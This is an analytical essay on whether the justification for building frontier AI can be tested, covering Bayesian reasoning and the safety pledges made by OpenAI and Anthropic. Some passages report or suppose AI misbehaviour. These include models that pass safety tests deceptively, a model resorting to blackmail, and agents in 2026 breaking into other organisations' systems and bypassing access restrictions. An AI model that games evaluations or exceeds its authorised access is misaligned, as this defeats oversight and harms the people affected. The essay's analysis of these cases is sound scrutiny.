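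The core claim in the case for building frontier AI is that a careful developer should be among those building the most advanced systems. The case also includes assumptions about how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it is to make safe, and how rivals will behave. In 2023 Anthropic made some fairly risky predictions. It thought the computing power used to train the largest models might grow about a thousandfold in five years, and that this could bring human-level performance on most tasks. The rapid progress since then supports this picture. But many people who think Anthropic should never have existed also expected rapid progress, so its success as a forecaster doesn't support the core claim.

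### Untested claims, false claims and moral claims

People often use "unfalsifiable" as an insult for claims they distrust. Amodei's forecast about cancer deaths, for example, could be falsified but hasn't been tested yet. We know the claim that no computer would ever beat a Go champion was falsifiable because DeepMind's program beat one.

No experiment could refute a moral principle, such as the principle that it is wrong to endanger people without their consent. We test moral principles by asking whether they are consistent and whether we can accept what they imply in particular cases, as Williams did with George and the weapons laboratory. The argument from participation includes the moral principle that lowering the total risk is enough to justify building something dangerous. A critic who objects that no observation could refute this principle has misunderstood what sort of claim it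 is, and should instead explain why it is wrong.

If we ask a developer for evidence that its work lowers the risk and it tells us how deeply it cares about safety, it has stated a value and left the factual question unanswered.

It also matters whether a claim is impossible to test in principle or only hard to test in practice. No observation could reveal Flew's gardener, but old emails and budgets are evidence about whether Google would have released something like ChatGPT without OpenAI. We can test most of the factual claims in the case for frontier AI at least partly with evidence like this.

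### The charge in terms of probability

We can use probability to measure how hard a claim is to test. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The larger the difference, the more we should change our minds.

Suppose a company is either guided by its mission or guided by profit, and we start by thinking that the two are equally likely. Let *a* be the chance of seeing some piece of evidence if the mission guides the company, and *b* the chance of seeing it if profit does. After seeing it, the probability that the mission guides the company is

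*a* / (*a* + *b*)

The following table applies this to two kinds of evidence, using invented numbers. The first is whether the company publishes a warning that AI is dangerous. The second is whether it keeps to a limit it has publicly set on the use of its products when doing so would mean giving up a large contract.

| What the company does | Chance if guided by mission | Chance if guided by profit | Probability of "guided by mission" afterwards |
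|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety warning | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Publishes no warning | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |
| Gives up the contract | 0.3 | 0.05 | 86% |
| Keeps the contract | 0.7 | 0.95 | 42% |

The warning barely changes the probability, however sincere it is, because a profit-seeking company might well publish one too. Warnings can make a product sound powerful, and they may please regulators. Ten warnings would raise the probability to 76% if they were independent, but they wouldn't be, since the same people would probably write all ten for the same reasons. Giving up the contract is much better evidence because it is a costly signal, an act that someone without the motive would be unlikely to take.

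Keeping the contract lowers the probability only to 42%, because even a company guided by its mission would usually keep it, perhaps thinking that the money would do more good than giving up the contract. Such claims are hard to falsify largely because sincere and insincere companies act the same way most of the time. For the same reason, critics can't treat every profitable decision as proof of greed.

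The numbers are also open to dispute. A critic might put the chance that a profit-seeking company would give up the contract at 0.2 instead of 0.05, because doing so brings good publicity. The probability would then rise only to 60%. Real companies have mixed motives, too. The example is about motive, while the case for frontier AI consists mostly of claims about effects, but the same rule applies to those claims. We can refute a claim decisively if we observe something that would be almost impossible if it were true. A claim is hard to falsify if everything we are likely to observe is about equally probable whether it is true or false. At least five features of the case for frontier AI make it harder to falsify.

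### Undefined terms

When a company promises that AGI will benefit humanity, it is unclear what would count as AGI, as a benefit, or as humanity. In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart sorted the main definitions of AGI by the choices behind them. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and his co-author Michael Bhaskar would give a machine $100,000 and see whether it could turn this into $1 million over several months. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested sending a machine into an ordinary American home to make coffee. The *Levels of AGI* framework leaves out physical tasks. A program that is very good at trading shares might pass Suleyman and Bhaskar's test but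 fail Wozniak's.

Researchers also disagree about whether a machine has to think as people do or only achieve the same results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that intelligence, like health, is partly an evaluative idea, so anyone who defines it has to decide which abilities are worth having, and even careful researchers can disagree about that. If they are right, more research won't reveal one correct definition.

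A company could still choose a definition of AGI and stick to it. If it doesn't, it can tell investors that AGI is close and tell disappointed patients that it is still some way off. "Benefit" is just as open to interpretation, since people could live longer while earning less, and "humanity" could mean people on average or every person.

### A comparison nobody can observe

The argument for participating in frontier AI development is hard to falsify because it compares the risk when a careful developer takes part with the risk when it stays out, and only one of these situations can ever happen. Suppose no AI has caused a catastrophe by 2045. The developer could say that its safety work prevented one, while critics could say that there was never much danger or that we were lucky. If there has been a catastrophe, the developer could say that it would have come sooner or been worse without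 its efforts.

Medical researchers solve this problem by giving a drug to some patients and not to others. Nobody can do the same with AI companies, because we have only one world. We also can't observe the risk directly, since a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance look the same whenever the catastrophe doesn't occur. Suppose we began by thinking that the risk was equally likely to be 10% or 20%. Reaching 2045 safely would be 90% likely if the risk were 10% and 80% likely if it were 20%, so it would raise the probability of the 10% figure from 50% to only 53%, which is as little as we learned from the safety warning.

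### Benefits that are still to come

Some promises, such as a company's claim that AI will cure cancer one day, can be proved right but never wrong, because they have no deadline. The claim that AI will cure most cancers by 2040 would be wrong if most cancers were still incurable after that year. Amodei's forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* is somewhere in between, because he allows 5 to 10 years but starts counting only when powerful AI arrives.

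Forecasters can also make a claim harder to refute, often quite properly, by giving a probability. In 2023 Anthropic argued that the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade was more than 10%. If none exists in 2033, that won't refute the estimate, since most things with a 10% or 20% chance don't happen. We can check a weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain by looking at hundreds of such days and seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of them. We can't check Anthropic's estimate this way, because human-level AI will arrive at most once.

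A promise of distant benefits can still be testable. The developer can say what we should see along the way, such as a drug entering trials by a certain year, and what it would conclude if we didn't see it.

### Evidence that counts either way

If a company that calls itself careful releases a powerful model and nothing goes wrong, its supporters can say this shows that careful development works. If somebody then uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, they can say this shows how dangerous the technology is and how badly we need careful developers. Popper criticised Adler's psychology on similar grounds, because it could explain equally well why one man would drown a child and another would die trying to save one.

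Probability theory rules this out. In the contract example, the company had a 17.5% chance of giving up the contract before we knew which motive guided it (halfway between 30% and 5%). Weighting each result by its chance of happening gives

0.175 × 86% + 0.825 × 42% = 50%

apart from rounding, which is where we started. This is always so. The probability we start with is an average of the probabilities we might end up with, so if one result raises it, the opposite result must lower it. Nobody can consistently expect to become more confident whatever happens.

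Supporters can partly answer that the two events bear on different premises. Their argument depends on AI being dangerous and the company being careful. An accident with the company's own model is evidence for the first premise but against the second. If a careful company has a 10% chance of such an accident in a given year and a careless one has a 30% chance, an accident lowers the probability that the company is careful from 50% to 25%. A year without one raises it to 56%, but also suggests that AI may be less dangerous than people feared. An accident at a rival would support both premises. Supporters go wrong when they count only the evidence in their favor from each event.

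Critics can make the same mistake. Some would call it marketing if a company published warnings and a cover-up if it didn't. They may be right about a particular company, but they can't count both publishing and not publishing as evidence that it is insincere.

### Wording that can change

A company can also replace its promise with one that is easier to satisfy. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission, and Musk's AI company changed its mission from understanding the universe to building tools for researchers. A system that caused several disasters before doing a great deal of good would have failed OpenAI's earlier mission but might fulfil the present one.

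A statement can also be revised for good reasons. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, *Levels of AGI* defines AGI by what a system can do, but says the definition could later include how the system works if scientists learn to measure that. This would make the definition more exact. Lakatos gives an example of a bad revision, in which a physicist says that all bodies obey Newton's laws except for seventeen that don't. The new law fits the facts better than the old one only because it covers fewer bodies.

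We can therefore ask whether a revised statement rules out more or less than the old one, and whether the company changed it before or after it got into difficulty. It helps if the company keeps the old version available and explains the change. Companies' safety pledges are more specific than their missions, so changes to them are easier to judge.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In 2023 Anthropic went further than most developers in describing what would change its plans. It set out three scenarios for how hard AI safety will be and said what it would do in each. In the optimistic scenario, its research would mainly speed up useful applications and might also help governments with problems such as job losses. In the intermediate one, Anthropic would find good safety methods and spread them. In the pessimistic one, where nobody can make very advanced AI safe, it would "sound the alarm"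 so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building it. If the problem were nearly that bad, people might halt AI progress while they worked on safety.

Anthropic thus has something useful to do in every scenario, just as a doctor does whether a patient is healthy, ill or dying. That isn't a fault in itself, but it means that learning which scenario we are in wouldn't, on its own, show that Anthropic was wrong to start building. The plan is testable because of the statement that in the pessimistic scenario "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". If Anthropic knew it was in that scenario and carried on anyway, it would be breaking its own rule.

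The company might not know, however, because the worst scenarios may look like the best ones and the signs could be "sudden and hard to spot". If its safety research goes well, it expects to produce models that pass even very hard tests. But a model might pass either because it is safe or because it has recognised the tests and is behaving well in order to pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe model passes 95% of the time and a deceptive one 90% of the time. If the two were equally likely before the test, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to only 51%. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, because a model that can fool one of them can probably fool the others.

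Anthropic's proposed solution was mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. The company thought that telling a safe model from a deceptive one was "nearly impossible" by other methods and "merely very difficult" by this one. If 95% of safe models but only 40% of deceptive ones passed an internal examination, a pass would raise the probability that a model is safe from 50% to 70%. Anthropic called this research "a big, risky bet", and its rule for stopping depends heavily on whether the research succeeds.

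Anthropic also said that everyone should act as if the pessimistic scenario might be true until there is sufficient evidence against it. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the more optimistic view, but the company didn't say how much evidence would be sufficient. It gave the failure of safety techniques as a key sign that the problem is insoluble, without specifying how many failures or years of trying it had in mind. Any alarm it raised would also have to be distinguishable from the warnings it already publishes. Another essay about the dangers of AI might not be, but shutting down its own laboratory certainly would be.

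### Joseph Rotblat

The physicist Joseph Rotblat helped build a dangerous technology for a reason that events could clearly invalidate. He hated the idea of an atomic bomb, but he feared that Germany would build one and thought the Allies needed their own to deter Hitler from using it. In early 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to make the bomb. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their attempt, and he left.

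Hardly anyone else left the Manhattan Project, although fear of a German bomb had brought many of the scientists to it. Some now hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan, and others wanted to see whether it would work. Ending the war may have been a good reason to continue, but it was not their original reason. If people always find a new reason when the old one fails, critics can refute each reason without affecting the work.

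Rotblat's reason was about a single rival, and Allied intelligence could find out what that rival was doing. In 2015, OpenAI's founders also had mainly one rival in mind, Google. Today the argument usually refers to less careful developers in general. If Google closed its AI laboratory, OpenAI could point to Meta, SpaceXAI or a Chinese company instead. This version is much harder to refute than one about a specific rival, though it may also describe the situation better, since there are now many rivals.

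An AI developer could still follow Rotblat's example by saying what would remove its reason for building. For example, it could promise to stop if an enforceable treaty stopped everyone else, or to reconsider if outside inspectors found its rivals equally careful. Rotblat's decision was easier because he could leave without closing anything down, and the others built the bomb without him.

### Whether the charge proves too much

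Defenders of frontier AI can reply that nobody can observe the alternative to any decision made only once. Historians can't rerun 1914 with Britain staying neutral, but they can still assess claims about the First World War by reading cabinet papers, comparing similar crises and asking what people expected at the time. We can study AI companies in the same way, and reports of how DeepMind and Facebook reacted to GPT-3 are already useful evidence about whether OpenAI sped up the race. The objection that the alternative can't be observed is therefore weak on its own, but it is stronger when a company keeps the relevant documents secret or refuses to say what it expects.

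If nobody can test whether Anthropic has lowered the risk of catastrophe, nobody can test whether it has raised that risk either. Critics therefore can't conclude that the justification is false just because it is hard to test. Popper himself thought that Freud and Adler had seen some important things, and that pseudo-science may happen to be right.

If an engineer wants to build a dam above a town, we expect the engineer to show that it will hold, rather than expecting the townspeople to show that it will burst. When neither side can prove its case about frontier AI, the same principle would put the burden of proof on developers, at least where they expose other people to serious danger. This is a moral principle about who may put others at risk. A developer could answer that frontier AI will be built anyway and that it only wants to take the place of a developer who would do it worse. But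 then it has to show that it would do better and that the AI really would be built without it.

A claim that is hard to test is most suspicious when someone is very confident in it. Carlsmith admits he is less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic does more good than harm. That uncertainty fits the available evidence better than certainty in either direction would.

### The same charge against the critics

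People who favour building advanced AI have accused those who fear it of the same fault. The founders of Mechanize, who also wrote the essay on technological inevitability, make this case at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They attack the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that present training methods will give AI systems strange preferences that nobody intended, and that once such systems are more powerful than people, they would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

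Barnett and colleagues want Yudkowsky and Soares's theory to predict something about the weaker systems we already have. They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand to see a murderous superintelligence first. Millions of people use today's systems every day, and hardly anyone catches one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this is weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly whatever is going on inside them. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office wants to poison everybody. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee today's fairly well-behaved language models, yet have always found new evidence compatible with their theory.

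The complaint about explaining things only afterwards is serious, and Lakatos made the same complaint about Marxism. The cookie analogy is less convincing. We dismiss the poisoning theory because we have known many colleagues and hardly any poisoners, but nobody has met a superintelligent AI. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that training produces friendly chatbots in either case, then friendly chatbots are not strong evidence against their theory or for the optimists' view that later systems will be safe.

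Barnett and colleagues also make an argument that is rather hard to falsify. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of bad behaviour, such as a Claude model resorting to blackmail and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these behaviours are human, not alien. But people behave badly in so many ways that it is hard to imagine an intelligible example that wouldn't count as human. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI systems act in alien ways when users give them strange inputs designed to trip them up, but they set this aside because they see no reason to expect a superintelligent AI to face such inputs. Drago has in turn called their theory of technological progress unfalsifiable.

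A reader commented on the essay that some arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. Anthropic made much the same point in 2023 to explain why it works on the largest models. If the lack of early evidence defeats Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, it also weakens one of Anthropic's main reasons for building frontier AI.

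### What would count against each claim

No single observation could refute the whole case for building frontier AI, because it combines predictions, comparisons, claims about motive and at least one moral principle. Most of its parts are easier to test separately.

| Claim | What would count against it | What makes this hard to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will bring very large benefits | Ten years after AI meets a definition chosen in advance, health and incomes are still following their old trends | Companies can say that the right kind of AI hasn't arrived |
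| The benefits would not come as soon by other means | Narrow tools or ordinary research produce the same cures first | Nobody knows what the money and talent would otherwise have achieved |
| The benefits will reach people widely | Most people who need a new cure still can't get it years later | The missions give no date and no share of the population |
| The benefits outweigh the harms and risks | A catastrophe, or measured harms larger than the gains | A risk can be high and leave no trace, and weighing gains against losses is partly a moral question |
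| Powerful AI is coming whether or not this developer takes part | Rivals slow down sharply after a leading developer leaves, or governments enforce a halt | No leading developer has left to see what happens |
| This developer is more careful than those who would take its place | Outside inspectors find its precautions no better than its rivals' | Developers control most of the evidence |
| By taking part, it lowers the total risk | Rivals' internal documents show that they sped up because of it and ignored its safety practices | Nobody can observe the risk in a world without it |
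| It would sound the alarm if AI could not be made safe | It finds strong evidence of this and carries on as before | The worst case may look like the best one until very late |
| Its mission guides its decisions | It repeatedly chooses profit when keeping to the mission would have cost little | Outsiders rarely learn what the alternatives were |
| Lowering the total risk is enough to justify building something dangerous | No observation, only moral argument and counterexamples | It is a moral principle, so it doesn't need to be falsifiable |

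## Whether promises made the justification testable

A company can make its good intentions easier to check by promising to do something it would rather not do. If a restaurant owner promises to close on any day when the council's inspector finds the fridge above 8°C, customers can find out whether he keeps his word, whereas they learn almost nothing from hearing that he cares about hygiene. Several AI developers have made promises of this kind. These promises are mainly relevant to the premise that a careful developer really is more careful than whoever would replace it, which outsiders can't easily check in any other way.

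The owner's promise has four marks of a good test. He stated the condition in advance, so he can't decide afterwards that a warm fridge wasn't what he meant. He set the threshold at 8°C instead of saying "too warm", which would have left room for argument. An inspector who doesn't work for him judges whether the condition is met. Keeping the promise costs him a day's takings, so a careless owner would be tempted to break it. A promise to close on Christmas Day would be just as precise, but most restaurants close then anyway, so we would learn little from seeing him keep it.

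Even a promise with all four marks makes only part of the case for building frontier AI testable, because a developer could keep every promise it made and still have sped up the race by joining it.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI made the boldest of these promises in its Charter, which Willison dates to April 2018. To avoid a late race to AGI, it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but suggested a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

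This was a striking offer from a company whose founders had set out to beat Google. It would probably have made the race safer, if Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are right that merging teams is usually better than adding new ones. OpenAI later cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

The condition is reasonably clear and keeping the promise would require an enormous sacrifice, but no single project may ever pass the threshold in the kind of crowded race that OpenAI wrote the clause to prevent. If "success" means reaching AGI first, four evenly matched companies have at most a 25% chance each, even if one of them is certain to get there within two years.

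The clause also has no outside judge. If Anthropic pulled ahead, OpenAI itself would decide whether it was losing and whether Anthropic deserved its trust. It could escape the promise by denying either, and few companies would want to admit both to their investors.

OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition. In April 2026 Altman published five new principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which doesn't mention the clause. Euronews reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That may overstate the change, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. But OpenAI (2026) wrote that month that the new principles guide its work, so it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by the old promise.

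The nearest thing to the clause in the new principles is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Altman doesn't say what would trigger this. He also promises to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", which would be a good reason to explain what happened to the clause.

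A different arrangement based on AGI seems to have ended the next day. Microsoft was due to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, and Willison noticed on 27 April that this no longer appeared true. OpenAI's mission still refers to AGI, but less now depends on whether anyone decides it has arrived.

### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI's next notable promise was to commit a fixed share of its computing power, or compute, to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the problem and dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Compute is scarce in AI research, so OpenAI couldn't use the team's chips for its products.

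OpenAI promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, which could be much less than a fifth of what it used in that time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units. The effort would then get 20 units, or 5 a year. If OpenAI used 50 units in the first year and tripled its use each year, it would use 2,000 units over the four years, and the promised 20 would be 1% of the total. In the fourth year, the effort's share would be less than half a per cent.

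OpenAI apparently didn't deliver even that. Half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never allocated it the promised computing power. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote at the time that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

OpenAI could argue that other teams' work counts towards the 20%, since it called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. Nobody outside the company can check this, because the pledge included no way to measure what counted as alignment research and no independent party to do it. We know about the dispute only because insiders talked to a reporter.

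The four years don't end until July 2027. If OpenAI's computing power has grown even roughly as fast as in the example, it could still provide the full amount with very little effect on its other work, and publish the figures. The announcement also said the team would solve the problem by then, and that promise looks much harder to fulfil.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic (2023) made a far more detailed promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect that September. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic's models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without help.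 Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Each level had its own safeguards. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not provide the safeguards its models required.

The procedure was quite precise. Anthropic would test a model each time the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold, and every three months. It would set the warning threshold well below the point of danger, so that a model couldn't pass from safe to dangerous between two tests. For self-copying, the threshold was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training it. The company also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

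This promise had a condition and thresholds, and keeping it could have required a very large sacrifice. Its main weakness was the lack of an independent judge, since Anthropic ran the tests and interpreted the results itself. The company's board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company put its level 3 safeguards into use, including programs that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says it developed these partly to comply. It also publicly reported that in the policy's first year it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created much risk.

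Anthropic dropped or narrowed some parts of the promise as they came closer to applying. In 2023 it committed to defining level 4 before it trained a level 3 model, but it dropped that commitment in March 2025, saying the requirement added unnecessary complexity. In May 2025 it introduced the level 3 safeguards and narrowed the security standard, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

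### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pledge. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund called the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models could now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.

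American politics had also moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. A single company might not be able to provide the safeguards for higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that protecting a model from the most capable spy agencies is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

Anthropic says it could have kept the pledge by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to satisfy, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. That is a fair point in its favour, because a company that only wanted to look good could have kept the pledge's wording and quietly made it meaningless.

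The new policy adds an argument about other developers. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. A company statement reported by Firstpost more bluntly attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

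Anthropic had considered almost the same argument in 2023 and rejected it. In a footnote to its original policy, the company said it would not relax its standards in response to what other companies' models could do. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. The table compares the two versions in three situations where its safeguards fall short.

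| Situation | Promise in 2023 | Promise in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay until it has a strong case for safety or loses its lead |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The argument from participation assumes the last of these situations, so Anthropic no longer promises to stop in the circumstances it gives as its reason for building frontier AI. The 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state heading recklessly for disaster.

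The 2026 promises also apply only to models that Anthropic judges capable of automating AI research. It would make that judgement if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed for reasons probably connected with automation. In July 2026 it clarified that a constant or slowing rate of progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. This makes some sense because Anthropic is worried about runaway acceleration, but it means AI could be doing much of the research without triggering the promises.

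The new policy is better than the old one on outside review. Anthropic must now publish reports on the risks of its models every few months. It must get an outside review if a report covers one of these highly capable models and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish whatever they find except confidential information. They can criticise a decision to release a model, but they can't stop it. About once a year, another outside party will check whether the company has followed its own procedures.

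### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. The company's defenders point out that the policy always included a procedure for changing it, and that Anthropic followed that procedure.

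Both sides can find support in how people at Anthropic described the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the new version, says the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if its rivals didn't make similar commitments. But it accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company is responsible for that. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. One reader replied on LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way.

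Anthropic's written policy clearly allowed its board to release the company from its pledge to pause, so Anthropic probably didn't break the pledge in the narrow sense. But a promise to pause is useful mainly because it will still apply when pausing has become unattractive. If employees told people to rely on the pledge for that reason, those people have a legitimate complaint, regardless of the policy's amendment procedure.

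### The promise not to push the frontier

The same reader had been asking about an older assurance that Anthropic would not advance the state of the art in AI. He believed the company had made this promise and broken it, but many of the employees he spoke to disagreed. They contrasted any vague assurances about capabilities with the Responsible Scaling Policy, which they called an explicit commitment that he should hold Anthropic to.

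Anthropic's written statements in 2023 were more limited. Those about withholding research and delaying the first Claude did not promise that it would never release the best model in the world. Someone who read them might well have expected Anthropic to stay slightly behind its competitors, and would have been surprised by the far more ambitious plan it gave investors that year.

This assurance has none of the four marks. People can't agree on what Anthropic said, let alone on how far ahead of its rivals a model would have to be to count as pushing the frontier. Critics therefore shouldn't treat it as proven that Anthropic broke a promise. But investors and recruits may have joined partly because of the assurance, and Anthropic could have corrected them at any time by stating publicly what it did and didn't promise.

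### Scorecards

Outsiders have also tried to assess many companies' promises at once. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, protecting them from theft and sharing information about dangers. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in 2024.

The original commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, so a company slightly behind the leaders could keep releasing models they didn't cover. For the September group, the White House changed the comparison to a company's own most advanced model. The commitments were also due to lapse once regulations covering the same issues took effect.

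*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

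A zero in this study means that the company disclosed nothing that earned a mark. The company might still have excellent security and keep quiet about it, though companies can usually describe their precautions in general terms without helping attackers. A company can also score well by publishing a policy that its staff ignore. OpenAI got the highest mark in the year after Fortune reported on its 20% pledge, which was not one of the eight commitments. Its score is good evidence that it disclosed more than its competitors, but weaker evidence that it was more careful.

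Aguirre's Future of Life Institute asks a panel of independent experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or D-. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep superintelligent AI under control. The institute isn't neutral, since it campaigns against the race to build such systems, but the ranking somewhat supports Anthropic's claim to be more careful than most of its rivals. Anthropic's low grade for long-term plans counts against the claim that its care is enough. The grades don't measure whether a company would have done less harm by not building frontier AI at all.

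Scoring a promise item by item can also miss whether the promise's purpose was met. In October 2026, critics published an *OpenAI Report Card* on the terms the company had agreed with California's attorney general. They found that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements of the term on nonprofit control "but not the intent".

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's training pauses in the summer of 2026 are the strongest evidence that frontier developers will sometimes stop, though they had little to do with promises. During a test of their hacking skills in July, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training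 run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026).

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

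In September OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering training, testing and most other use of tools by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India (2026) linked this to an agent that had bypassed a restriction on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press (2026) linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had more safeguards in place. A few days later Reuters (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

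These decisions surely cost money, and they count against the view that a frontier developer will never put safety before speed. It is harder to say how much they show that a developer cares about safety. A company whose software has just broken into someone else's computers might well stop for a few weeks even if it cared only about profit, because it could be sued or lose customers. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is perhaps better evidence, because OpenAI acted on internal tests before the public had used the model.

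The pauses also followed incidents, and the companies chose the length and scope themselves. An outsider could not have predicted in June what would make OpenAI stop training in July, or what would let it resume. If it had continued, nobody could have pointed to a broken promise. The pledge that Anthropic removed in February would have made such decisions more predictable, though Anthropic paused some of its training anyway.

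The pauses were too short to test Anthropic's claim that stopping alone lets careless developers set the pace. Companies take many months to develop a model, so anything a rival released in August or September was well under way before OpenAI paused. A pause of a year would be a proper test, but no leading developer has tried one.

### Evaluators inside the building

On 12 September 2026, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Altman agreed that the frontier needed to be paced and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

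This could provide the judge that almost all the earlier promises lacked. An evaluator who works inside a company can see test results before a release and notice when staff have worries that the official report leaves out. OpenAI's quick agreement is also modest evidence for the race to the top, although both companies had just had embarrassing security failures and had other reasons to welcome inspectors.

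How much embedded evaluators can test depends largely on their terms. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish is closer to a consultant than to a judge. Evaluators also need thresholds to judge against. If the company never promised to stop at a given result, they can only record it. Anthropic's old pledge had the opposite weakness, because it set thresholds without an independent judge.

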